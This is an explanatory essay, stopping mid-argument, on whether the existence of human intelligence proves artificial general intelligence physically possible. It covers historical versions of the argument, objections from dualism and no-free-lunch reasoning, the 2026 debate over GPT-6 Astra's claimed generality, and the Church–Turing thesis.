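# Whether the existence of biological intelligence shows that artificial general intelligence is physically possible

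## What is the argument from biology, and what is it meant to prove?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, at human level or better. One of the oldest arguments that such a system could exist starts from human beings. People are intelligent and consist of ordinary matter, so ordinary matter can be intelligent. If natural processes could arrange matter that way, perhaps engineers could too. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have all relied on some version of this argument, often stating it in a single sentence while discussing something else.

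Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. That intelligence comes from the workings of a physical brain.
3. What one physical system does, another system, one that somebody built, could also do.
4. So AGI is physically possible.

Something is physically possible, in the sense used here, if the laws of nature do not rule it out, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to do it. It is feasible if people could gather the knowledge, time, money and materials it requires. A road bridge from Lisbon to New York is physically possible but not feasible. Much of the disagreement over the argument comes from people defending the possibility of AGI against opponents who were attacking its feasibility.

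The word "made" in the definition also matters, because it excludes intelligence produced by biological reproduction. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that reproduction is currently the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, and nobody disputes that it works.

### Three early versions

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie published the argument anonymously in *Machine Man*, in Leiden, towards the end of 1747. He held that a human being differs from an ape roughly as an elaborate planetary clock differs from a watch, with more wheels and springs but the same sort of thing. Gunderson (1964) recounts in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* that La Mettrie thought "another Prometheus" might some day make a mechanical man who could talk. La Mettrie had no idea how anyone would do it. He thought it possible partly because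 he believed people are already machines, and partly because of what the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built. Vaucanson's mechanical flute player had taken more skill than his mechanical duck, and La Mettrie reasoned that a talking man would take more skill again. The first reason supports his conclusion much better than the second.

Two centuries later, in his recollections, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy listed La Mettrie's book among the influences that led to his own field. McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer study at Dartmouth College in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested funding for the study, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that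 a machine can be made to simulate it". This conjecture is about describing intelligence and doesn't mention brains, so someone could accept everything La Mettrie wrote about matter without accepting it.

McCarthy and colleagues also wrote that if a machine can do a job, people can program an automatic calculator to simulate the machine. Combined with La Mettrie's claim that a human being is a machine, this implies that people can program a computer to simulate a human being. McCarthy and colleagues thought existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that people couldn't write good enough programs.

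The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby gave a recent version of the argument in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He introduced himself as a machine that thinks, and wrote that machines that think like humans must be possible because they have been "overrunning the landscape" for millennia. He spent one sentence on this, to dismiss what he regarded as leftover metaphysical objections. Most of the essay explains why building such machines is hard. In Tooby's view, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, because a program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, and evolution had to bundle a great many specialised programs together. He therefore thought that many AI researchers were looking for the wrong thing, which is consistent with his certainty that thinking machines are possible.

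### Who would deny each premise

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) gives the usual grounds for saying that humans have general intelligence: they think abstractly, reason about causes, use language, accumulate culture, and solve problems flexibly across essentially all domains. Other animals have more specialized abilities, such as echolocation in bats and navigation in migratory birds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet asked whether human intelligence is general in an absolute sense, extending to every possible task in the universe, or merely broad. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) answers that it is not general in that sense, because people are general only within the domains they can reach. This is a serious objection if "AGI" means a universal problem-solver. It does little to weaken the argument above, because the definition of AGI is based on the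 range of tasks humans can do, a standard that humans can hardly fail to meet.

Dualists in the tradition of Descartes reject the premise about the physical brain because they think the mind, or some part of it, is not physical. Most philosophers now probably do not reject it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes physicalism as probably the dominant contemporary view, and states it as the thesis that a system's mental state cannot change without some change in its physical state.

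However, dualists need to reject the premise only if they believe both that a nonphysical mind directs the brain and that nobody could reproduce or imitate what that mind does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. A dualist who believes that conscious experience is nonphysical, but that the physical brain produces everything people say and do, can accept the argument, provided that "intelligence" means what a system can do and not what it feels like to be one. Chalmers takes roughly this position. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, and for the purposes of his argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour.

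A second doubt about this premise is that intelligence may depend on the body as well as the brain. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of her field. She cited results from psychology and linguistics which indicate that many abstract concepts, perhaps all of them, develop from physical, body-based models. If she is right, the premise should say that intelligence comes from the workings of a brain in a body. Bodies are physical too, so the argument still works, but there would be more to build.

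The argument depends mainly on its third premise, that a built system could do what a natural one does. That premise is hard to assess because it covers two very different things.

Take the safest reading first. Imagine that someone assembles, atom by atom, an exact copy of a living human being. Matter that a person put in place obeys the same laws as matter that grew there, so the copy ought to think as the original does. Even famous critics of AI accept something like this. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote the philosopher John Searle's view that only a machine could think, and only very special machines, "namely brains and machines with internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". Their own position is similar. They deny that computation is enough for consciousness, which they tie to the physical dynamics of metabolism, and they leave open the possibility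 of artificial consciousness. (Consciousness and intelligence may come apart, so a critic of machine consciousness is not automatically a critic of AGI.)

An artificial human made of flesh would satisfy the definition of AGI, but it is not what people have in mind when they argue about AI. The less the built system resembles a brain, the more useful the argument's conclusion is, and the more support its premise needs.

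Emulating a natural system means reproducing its own mechanism, part by part, so that the same behaviour results. Chalmers uses "emulation" for a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Matching a system's function means producing the same useful result by any mechanism. A pocket calculator, for example, matches a clerk's function at arithmetic without emulating anything inside the clerk's head. The existence of brains directly supports the possibility of emulation, because they provide a working mechanism to copy. It does not settle whether some other mechanism could match the whole of human cognition.

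Some people accept that the brain is physical but still reject the argument's conclusion. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe themselves as strict materialists and hold that AGI is impossible. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for the brain's dynamics, because the brain and its surroundings form a complex system that mathematics models only partially. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. By the definitions used here, theirs is an argument against feasibility, although they call the result mathematical impossibility. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport made a similar complaint about their earlier book, saying they had shown that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not that it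 is logically impossible.

The argument's conclusion could be true even if one of its premises is false. If the Cartesian dualist is right, human intelligence is not an example of a purely physical system doing general cognitive work, so the argument from biology gives no reason to think a machine could do that work. Some machine might still be able to do it in a different way.

### Five claims that sound alike

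People cite the argument in support of at least five different statements. In rising order of what they demand:

1. Some physical system has general intelligence.
2. An artificial physical system could have it.
3. A digital computer could have it.
4. People can build one with resources they could gather.
5. They will do so by a given date.

The first two premises establish claim 1, and adding the third establishes claim 2. The later claims on the list need support from elsewhere, but it is easy to move on to them without noticing this.

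Even the step from claim 1 to claim 2 needs a further assumption, that intelligence depends on how a system works now and not on where it came from. Genuine Roman coins, for example, are entirely physical, but no mint today can produce one. Being a Roman coin is partly a matter of history, so even a perfect copy would be a forgery. If intelligence were like that, a physical system could have it but no artificial system ever could. The assumption is very plausible for intelligence in the sense of ability, because a copy of a mathematician that proves the same theorems has proved them.

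Claim 3 is about computers. The standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation is the Turing machine, which consists of a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. An ordinary computer with enough memory and time can compute anything a Turing machine can. If brains rely on some physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, a device that used the same process might still think, so claim 2 would hold, but claim 3 could fail.

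The mathematician Roger Penrose defends almost exactly this combination. Penrose (1990) argued that the laws of physics may allow action that no computer can properly simulate, probably where present theory has an important gap. In a Times Higher Education interview, *The ascendancy of man*, he said that a genuinely intelligent non-human device, perhaps not even a biological one, is possible in principle, but "it certainly is not going to be via computing". Getting from claim 2 to claim 3 requires assuming that he is wrong about the physics, or at least that whatever the brain does beyond computation makes no difference to its abilities. The usual support for this step is the idea that computers can simulate any physical process.

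Claim 4 is about how much computation is needed. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Landgrebe and Smith put the human brain at roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Suppose, very generously, that a program needed only one FLOP to update each particle. A modern AI chip runs at on the order of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a million of them would take about 28 hours to update every particle once. Molecular simulations usually advance by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per update. Simulating one second of thought would therefore take this machine more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

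That computer could do what a brain does, but nobody will ever run it. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, likewise argues, without the arithmetic, that simulating a brain's physics finely enough would produce intelligent behaviour, but that doing so at the level of atoms would be totally infeasible. AI researchers instead hope that a far coarser description, or a different mechanism altogether, will be enough. That is the extra premise in claim 4, and the existence of brains alone does not support it.

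Claim 5 also depends on human choices. Astronauts had landed on the Moon six times by the end of 1972. Anyone who forecast then that people would land again by 1990 was wrong, but lack of ability had little to do with it. Chalmers allows for this in his argument with "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, such as a nuclear war that might set technology back enormously, disinclination and active prevention.

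The later claims on the list do not always depend on the earlier ones. If people learned to harness the unknown physics that Penrose proposes, they could build an AGI that was not a digital computer. They would then have what claim 4 is mostly about, even though claim 3 was false. Chalmers also allows for a non-computational AI, since nothing in his argument requires an AI to be a computational system.

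### Existence proof and analogy

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving one example of it. Birds are heavier than air and can fly, so heavier-than-air flight is possible. This conclusion does not depend on how closely birds resemble aircraft, and no later discovery about feathers could overturn it.

Analogies work differently, because they depend on two cases being alike in the respects that matter. Inventors failed to fly for a long time and then succeeded with machines that do not flap, so perhaps AI will also arrive by a route that ignores how neurons work. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar inference when he compared computing power with the engine power that early aircraft needed. This reasoning could well be right, but every relevant difference between aviation and AI weakens it. Writers on AI often mention birds and the Wright brothers together, which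 makes the analogy seem as certain as the proof from birds that heavier-than-air flight is possible.

La Mettrie did much the same with Vaucanson's automata, a duck and a flute player. If humans are talking machines, they are an existence proof that a talking machine is possible. Vaucanson's skill in building the two automata was a fairly weak reason to expect that someone more skilful could build one that talked.

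An existence proof is certain, but it covers only the kind of thing its example shows. A sparrow, for instance, does not prove that a machine can carry a passenger. The human brain proves somewhat more than the bare possibility of human-level cognition. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, it makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy. Human-level cognition therefore does not inherently need a power station or a warehouse, at least when it runs on neurons. The brain does not show whether silicon can come close to that efficiency.

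The brain is an example only of what humans can already do, so the argument from biology also does not show that better-than-human intelligence is possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues separately that the brain is limited in cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and that some possible artificial systems would not share these limits. It is sensible to infer from this that such systems could surpass humans, and it would be odd if the human brain happened to sit at the limit of what physics allows.

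An existence proof also doesn't show how to find or build the thing it proves possible. For example, mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this leaves open whether training on finite data will ever find the right network. The brain is a little more helpful because people can study it, but knowing that it produces intelligence is still far from knowing how.

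### Why forecasters care

A forecast of when AGI will arrive contains a judgement about whether it can arrive at all. Since nobody can build what is not feasible, the chance of AGI by some year breaks into two factors:

P(AGI by year T) = P(AGI is feasible) × P(someone builds it by year T, given that it is feasible)

A forecaster who puts the first factor at 0.8 and the second, for 2040, at 0.5 should give AGI by 2040 a 40% chance. If the first factor is zero, the product is zero for every year. New evidence can never raise a probability of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, new evidence multiplies the old probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. No future result in AI could therefore change the estimate of a forecaster who starts from "impossible".

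The argument from biology is a strong reason not to start from a probability of zero. It does not establish the 0.8, because feasibility requires more than physical possibility, and it has almost no bearing on the second factor.

Accepting that AGI is possible does little to settle when it will arrive, as the views of two physicalist optimists show. Before the era of large language models, the physicist David Deutsch wrote in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that AGI must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics. In the same passage, he judged that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects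 AGI Within Three Years*. Neither man doubts that AGI is possible. Their outlooks differ because of the progress each had seen in the field, and the existence of brains provides no evidence about that progress.

The starting point also matters because human-level AI could have very large effects. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than one-half. He was mainly interested in the "intelligence explosion" that might follow, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The possible results ranged from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race. He argued that even a small chance of such outcomes is reason enough to think about what form the explosion might take and whether anyone can influence it.

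## Are humans, or the AI systems of 2026, examples of general intelligence?

The argument from biology depends on humans being an example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they are not. On a podcast in December 2025, he called general intelligence an illusion. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because a brain can't explore the possible sequences of moves fast enough or hold enough of them in memory.

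Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but called brains "extremely general" because a system with this kind of architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

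LeCun and three co-authors then replied in print with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task. They say humans can do neither. They think it far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they add, it makes little difference, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

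### Chess and Turing machines

The chess example conflates how many things people can do with how well they do them. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as barely articulate but general. Similarly, a cheap chess computer beats nearly everyone at chess but can do nothing else, while a person who loses to it can also learn bridge, Portuguese and tax law.

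Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution. Chess is an awkward example for this claim, because playing it did not help our ancestors survive, yet millions of people play it passably. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of a computer. This is true, but it is again a point about how well people play.

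Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also has problems. With enough extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern one can, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Running a program that somebody else supplies is different from working out what the program should be. A computer also couldn't learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, we can define a string in which each symbol is the opposite of what the program predicts. The string is computable, since anyone can produce it by running the program and flipping its predictions, but the program will get every symbol wrong, however much of the string it has seen.

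His remark about inventing chess is a better argument. Human brains have barely changed since people lived by hunting and gathering, yet people have since taken up algebra, contract law and aircraft design. Evolution produced an ability that extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it. This is a fairly ordinary sense of "general", and it doesn't require anyone to be good at everything.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

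LeCun's more mathematical reason for thinking that nothing could be completely general is the "no free lunch" theorem, which Hassabis also accepts. David Wolpert proved it for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search methods in 1997.

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day. A learner sees its state on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict its state on Wednesday. There are eight possible histories. The table compares a rule that predicts Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday with a rule that predicts it will be the opposite.

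| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | right | wrong |
| off | off | on | wrong | right |
| off | on | off | wrong | right |
| off | on | on | right | wrong |
| on | off | off | right | wrong |
| on | off | on | wrong | right |
| on | on | off | wrong | right |
| on | on | on | right | wrong |

Each rule predicts Wednesday correctly in four of the eight possible histories, and so does any other rule. Whatever the learner saw on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two histories fit, and they differ only in whether the lamp is lit on Wednesday, so any prediction is right in one of them. Watching for longer doesn't help. If the record covers n days and the learner has seen m of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ histories fit, and the lamp is lit on any given unseen day in exactly half of them.

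A learner can therefore do better than chance only if some histories are more likely than others and its rule works well on the likely ones. If the lamp's owner usually leaves it alone, the rule "same as Tuesday" will usually be right.

LeCun concludes from this that there can never be a completely general intelligence. He is right if "completely general" means beating chance on average over every possible task. But a physicist, a tossed coin and a rule that always outputs "off" would all get the same score by that standard, so it can't be measuring what anybody means by intelligence. The theorem also applies to every possible learner, so it is no reason to think humans are more specialised than some other mind might be.

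The average comes out this way because nearly all the possible tasks contain nothing to learn. Over twenty days, the lamp has 1,048,576 possible histories. There are fewer than 1,024 descriptions shorter than ten binary digits, so fewer than 1,024 histories can have one. More than 99.9% of the histories therefore have no description shorter than half their own length. LeCun similarly observes that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity.

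The "tiny sliver" of problems that people can handle may therefore include a large part of the problems that have any pattern to find, but it may not. People surely miss patterns that some other learner would catch, such as a simple rule hidden in a list of a million numbers, and the theorem doesn't establish how many.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a target. They ask that a definition be achievable in theory, internally consistent and measurable, and they find fault with seven well-known definitions. They argue that two are unachievable because they demand strong performance over too vast a range of tasks for any system with finite resources. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is not measurable in their view because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. They consider the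 other four inconsistent because these call something "general" although it covers only a limited set of tasks, in most cases the ones humans do. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, is one of these four.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to get the best results, and cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on predicting protein structures. They also cite ecology, where an organism with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

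This may be good advice about what to build, but it is a weak argument that general systems can't exist. Decathletes exist even though specialist sprinters beat them over 100 metres. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing left for each, but this assumes that each task needs its own supply. Someone who has learned arithmetic doesn't have to learn it again for carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure, and warn that it can do harm when they compete.

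The goal they propose instead is also at least as ambitious as the one they reject. A system that could learn to beat people at anything people do would fairly quickly meet most definitions of AGI.

LeCun accepts the conclusion of the argument from biology. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He called his disagreement a question of vocabulary and objected to the word "general".

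### Whatever humans can do

The argument doesn't need the word "general". Let H stand for the cognitive tasks that humans can do. The first premise is then "humans can do the tasks in H", and the conclusion is that a built system that does them is physically possible. The other premises don't change.

The new first premise is true whether or not humans are specialised, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to doubt it. The conclusion now covers only H, but the original argument did not support anything broader either.

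In the restated version, some brain can do each task in H, but no single brain can do them all. A typical surgeon, for example, can't prove theorems in number theory. If AGI means one system that can do nearly everything that people can do collectively, then no individual person is an example of it.

One way to repair this is to take a group of people as the example, since a group is also a physical system. The brains of ten thousand specialists, at about 20 watts each, use about 200 kilowatts in total, so even this larger example needs only a modest amount of power. Another way is to require only that the system be able to learn any of the tasks, which a healthy infant perhaps can, though not all of them in one lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish systems that can do a task immediately from systems that can learn it.

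Brains also don't do these things unaided. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and writing only about 5,000, so for most of human history nobody could do much of what now belongs to H. Hassabis's examples of what brains have achieved range from science to the 747, but building a 747 also took schools, libraries and factories. A person who had never learned a language would be poor evidence that matter can do algebra. Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine also fits a person with pencil and paper better than a brain alone. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk doing sums, with paper supplying the memory that the clerk's head lacks.

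None of this counts against the physical possibility of AGI, because speech and books are physical too, but it does affect what someone would have to build. An engineer who copied only a newborn's brain would have to raise the copy for twenty years before it could do anyone's job. A machine can instead take in an existing culture, as large language models do when they train on a great deal of human writing.

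Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests that language models became general because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser objects that this isn't how language works in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. But those people had usually spent decades learning and thinking with the help of language. Their cases show that an adult can reason without it, but not whether a child could develop the same abilities without it.

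### Is there already a machine example?

A machine with general intelligence would make the brain unnecessary as an existence proof. If people had already built an AGI that runs on digital computers, it would establish all but the last of the five claims at once, without any inference from nature to engineering.

Some people think AGI already exists. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed it had reached AGI. "I think we're there," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). His view was not OpenAI's official position (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), and he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same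 briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed AGI on a podcast as a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026). But Siegler says that Altman, like Brockman, also suggested people might look back on this as the moment AGI arrived. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, one of two Australian researchers whose reactions Information Age reports, examined OpenAI's definitions. If AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans", she asked, then smarter than which humans, at what, and using which tools? The company's charter refers instead to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of professional work,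 GDPval, but published no result on it for Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Brockman gave weight to a different test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra two scores, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness.

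The same complaint could be made about the clerk with his pencil and paper, yet people credit a proof to the mathematician even if she needed a notebook to work it out. A fair comparison has to allow humans and models similar help. If people's tools count when we judge whether they have general intelligence, a model's harness should count too, provided that it only helps the model remember and act and doesn't contain the solutions.

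Even a perfect score would not show whether Astra is a general intelligence. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the system to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

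### The ceiling and the floor

At their best, the AI systems of late 2026 far exceed what most people can do. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It also set records on several evaluations in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. In a post that Marcus reproduces, the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3.

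Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Fried explains that a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Very few people have that skill. Astra does routine work too. Information Age reports that, according to Brockman, it often gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages at superhuman speed.

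Reliability is a separate question. On the day Astra was released, Fried wrote that it remained to be seen whether it could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors, and Marcus thought the key question was how robust its abilities are. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun described a typical failure of language models, in which a system that seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look stupid because nobody trained it on one particular version of a question. Developers can train a model on the common questions, he said, but there are endlessly many others. He also said that current systems don't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. His remarks were published months before Astra's release, so they give a reason to look for such failures in Astra but don't show that it has them.

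These systems are general in Musser's sense of breadth. Astra can format a legal contract, lay out a circuit board and help with number theory, and no earlier kind of machine had that range. It is harder to say whether they do "nearly all" cognitive tasks "at human level or better", because their best results don't show how often they fail at easier things. How many such failures a definition should allow is partly a matter of choice. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago with the early language models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before the companies did, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster.

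Hassabis asks for more, namely the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, described by Kanchwala, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He forecasts that AGI is still a few years off. Almost no human would pass the test, and Einstein himself relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics. A system could also pass it and still fail at something an eight-year-old can do.

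### What the brain still adds

An existence proof of general intelligence needs an example that both sides accept. Humans qualify, at least if general intelligence means being able to do whatever humans can do, but GPT-6 Astra does not yet qualify.

The people who deny that today's systems are general usually do so by comparing them with humans. When Walsh says that an eight-year-old can do things Astra can't, he is also saying that a physical system can do those things, namely the eight-year-old. The same goes for an objection from Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to devour the entire internet. No person has read more than a minute fraction of it, so learning from far less text must be physically possible. (Bach hopes for systems that are more compact than people and have read less than people. The brain is no example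 of that.)

AI systems now supply some of the evidence that once had to come from humans. La Mettrie needed human beings to show that a machine could talk. Today AI systems can talk, play chess and help to improve a result in number theory, though critics who regard them as mere imitations of intelligence would still need the human example. Everyone else needs it only for the abilities that machines still lack, such as learning quickly from little data or, if LeCun is right, understanding the physical world. The human example shows that matter can have these abilities, but it doesn't show that larger language models will acquire them. LeCun told Manyika that machines will match people in every domain, but that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

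## Why think that a computer could do what a brain does?

The existence of brains shows that some arrangement of matter can think. A digital computer is a special arrangement of matter that moves from one state to the next in separate steps, following a finite list of rules, and a brain does not obviously work that way. Getting from claim 2 (an artificial physical system could have general intelligence) to claim 3 (a digital computer could) therefore takes a further argument, for which people usually cite the Church-Turing thesis.

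### Two theses with nearly the same name

The thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936 holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a human clerk could calculate with pencil and paper by following a fixed rule. Turing supported this by arguing that the clerk can tell apart only so many symbols, take in only so many squares of paper at once, and be in only so many relevant states of mind. A finite table of rules can therefore cover every situation she might meet.

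The physical Church-Turing thesis is a much stronger claim. It holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, including storms, digestion and the firing of neurons. The clerk's limits with pencil and paper are not evidence for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Church's and Turing's arguments for their own theses give no support to a thesis about simulating physical systems.

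Church's thesis implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain only if somebody can describe the brain's operations precisely as a set of steps, and whether that is possible is disputed. People still treat the thesis as if it showed this by itself. Even Searle, who denies that running a program is enough for having a mind, wrote that a digital computer's ability to simulate the brain follows "trivially" from the thesis.

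Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the related mistake of inferring computationalism, the view that inner computations explain mental capacities, from the Church–Turing thesis. He found the most prominent arguments of this kind unsound, which leaves computationalism as an empirical hypothesis. Claim 3 is weaker than computationalism, though. A computer can simulate a river even though the river computes nothing, and it might simulate a brain in the same way.

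### Deutsch's physical principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) tried to turn the physical thesis into a principle of physics. He proposed that a single universal computer, operating "by finite means", could perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. He called a simulation perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original, even statistically. A computer operates by finite means if each step takes some minimum time and changes only a finite part of the machine, according to a rule that someone could write down in full.

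A Turing machine does not meet this standard if classical physics is true. A classical pendulum can be at any point on a continuous arc, but the possible inputs on a tape can be listed one by one, and no list can include every point on an arc. Deutsch instead described a universal quantum computer, whose memory consists of two-state parts that can be in a superposition, a combination of both states. He argued that this machine could perfectly simulate every real finite system, as far as anyone could tell from the known interactions in nature.

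A Turing machine can calculate every function of whole numbers that Deutsch's quantum computer can. Someone with enough paper could work out the quantum computer's behaviour by multiplying matrices, though extremely slowly. As Quanta Magazine (2015) explains, allowing quantum computers does not change which physical processes a computer can simulate in principle. An ordinary computer can simulate them to any desired accuracy, if not perfectly.

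Deutsch regarded his principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He gave the example of a theory predicting a device that could tell within a set time whether any given program would ever stop running. Turing had proved that no Turing machine can do this for every program, but Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that could. In his view, people can build calculators only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit physical models of arithmetic.

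In his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, he used the principle to argue for AGI. According to the universality of computation, some program on a general-purpose computer could emulate everything that physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so if the principle is true, some program could do what a brain does, which is claim 3.

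It is less clear whether anyone has proved the principle. Deutsch wrote in the longer version of the essay, in the magazine Aeon, that he had proved universality in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he stated the crucial claim about his quantum computer without proof, and treats the physical thesis as an open question. Quanta Magazine describes deriving the principle from the laws of physics as something people might attempt. Any such proof has to start from some set of physical laws, probably those of quantum theory, so it can't rule out that the true laws are different, as Roger Penrose has conjectured.

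Claim 3 requires only that a computer can simulate the processes brains use, which is weaker than the full physical thesis. Physicists have described systems that might violate that thesis, such as a computer proposed by István Németi and colleagues that exploits the slowing of time near a rotating black hole. An observer there could receive, within a finite time by their own clock, the result of a computation that runs forever on Earth. If such a machine is possible, the physical thesis is false, but claim 3 is unaffected because brains don't use this effect.

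### The emulation argument

Chalmers set out the route through brain simulation as a formal argument. "AI" here means artificial intelligence of at least human level.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
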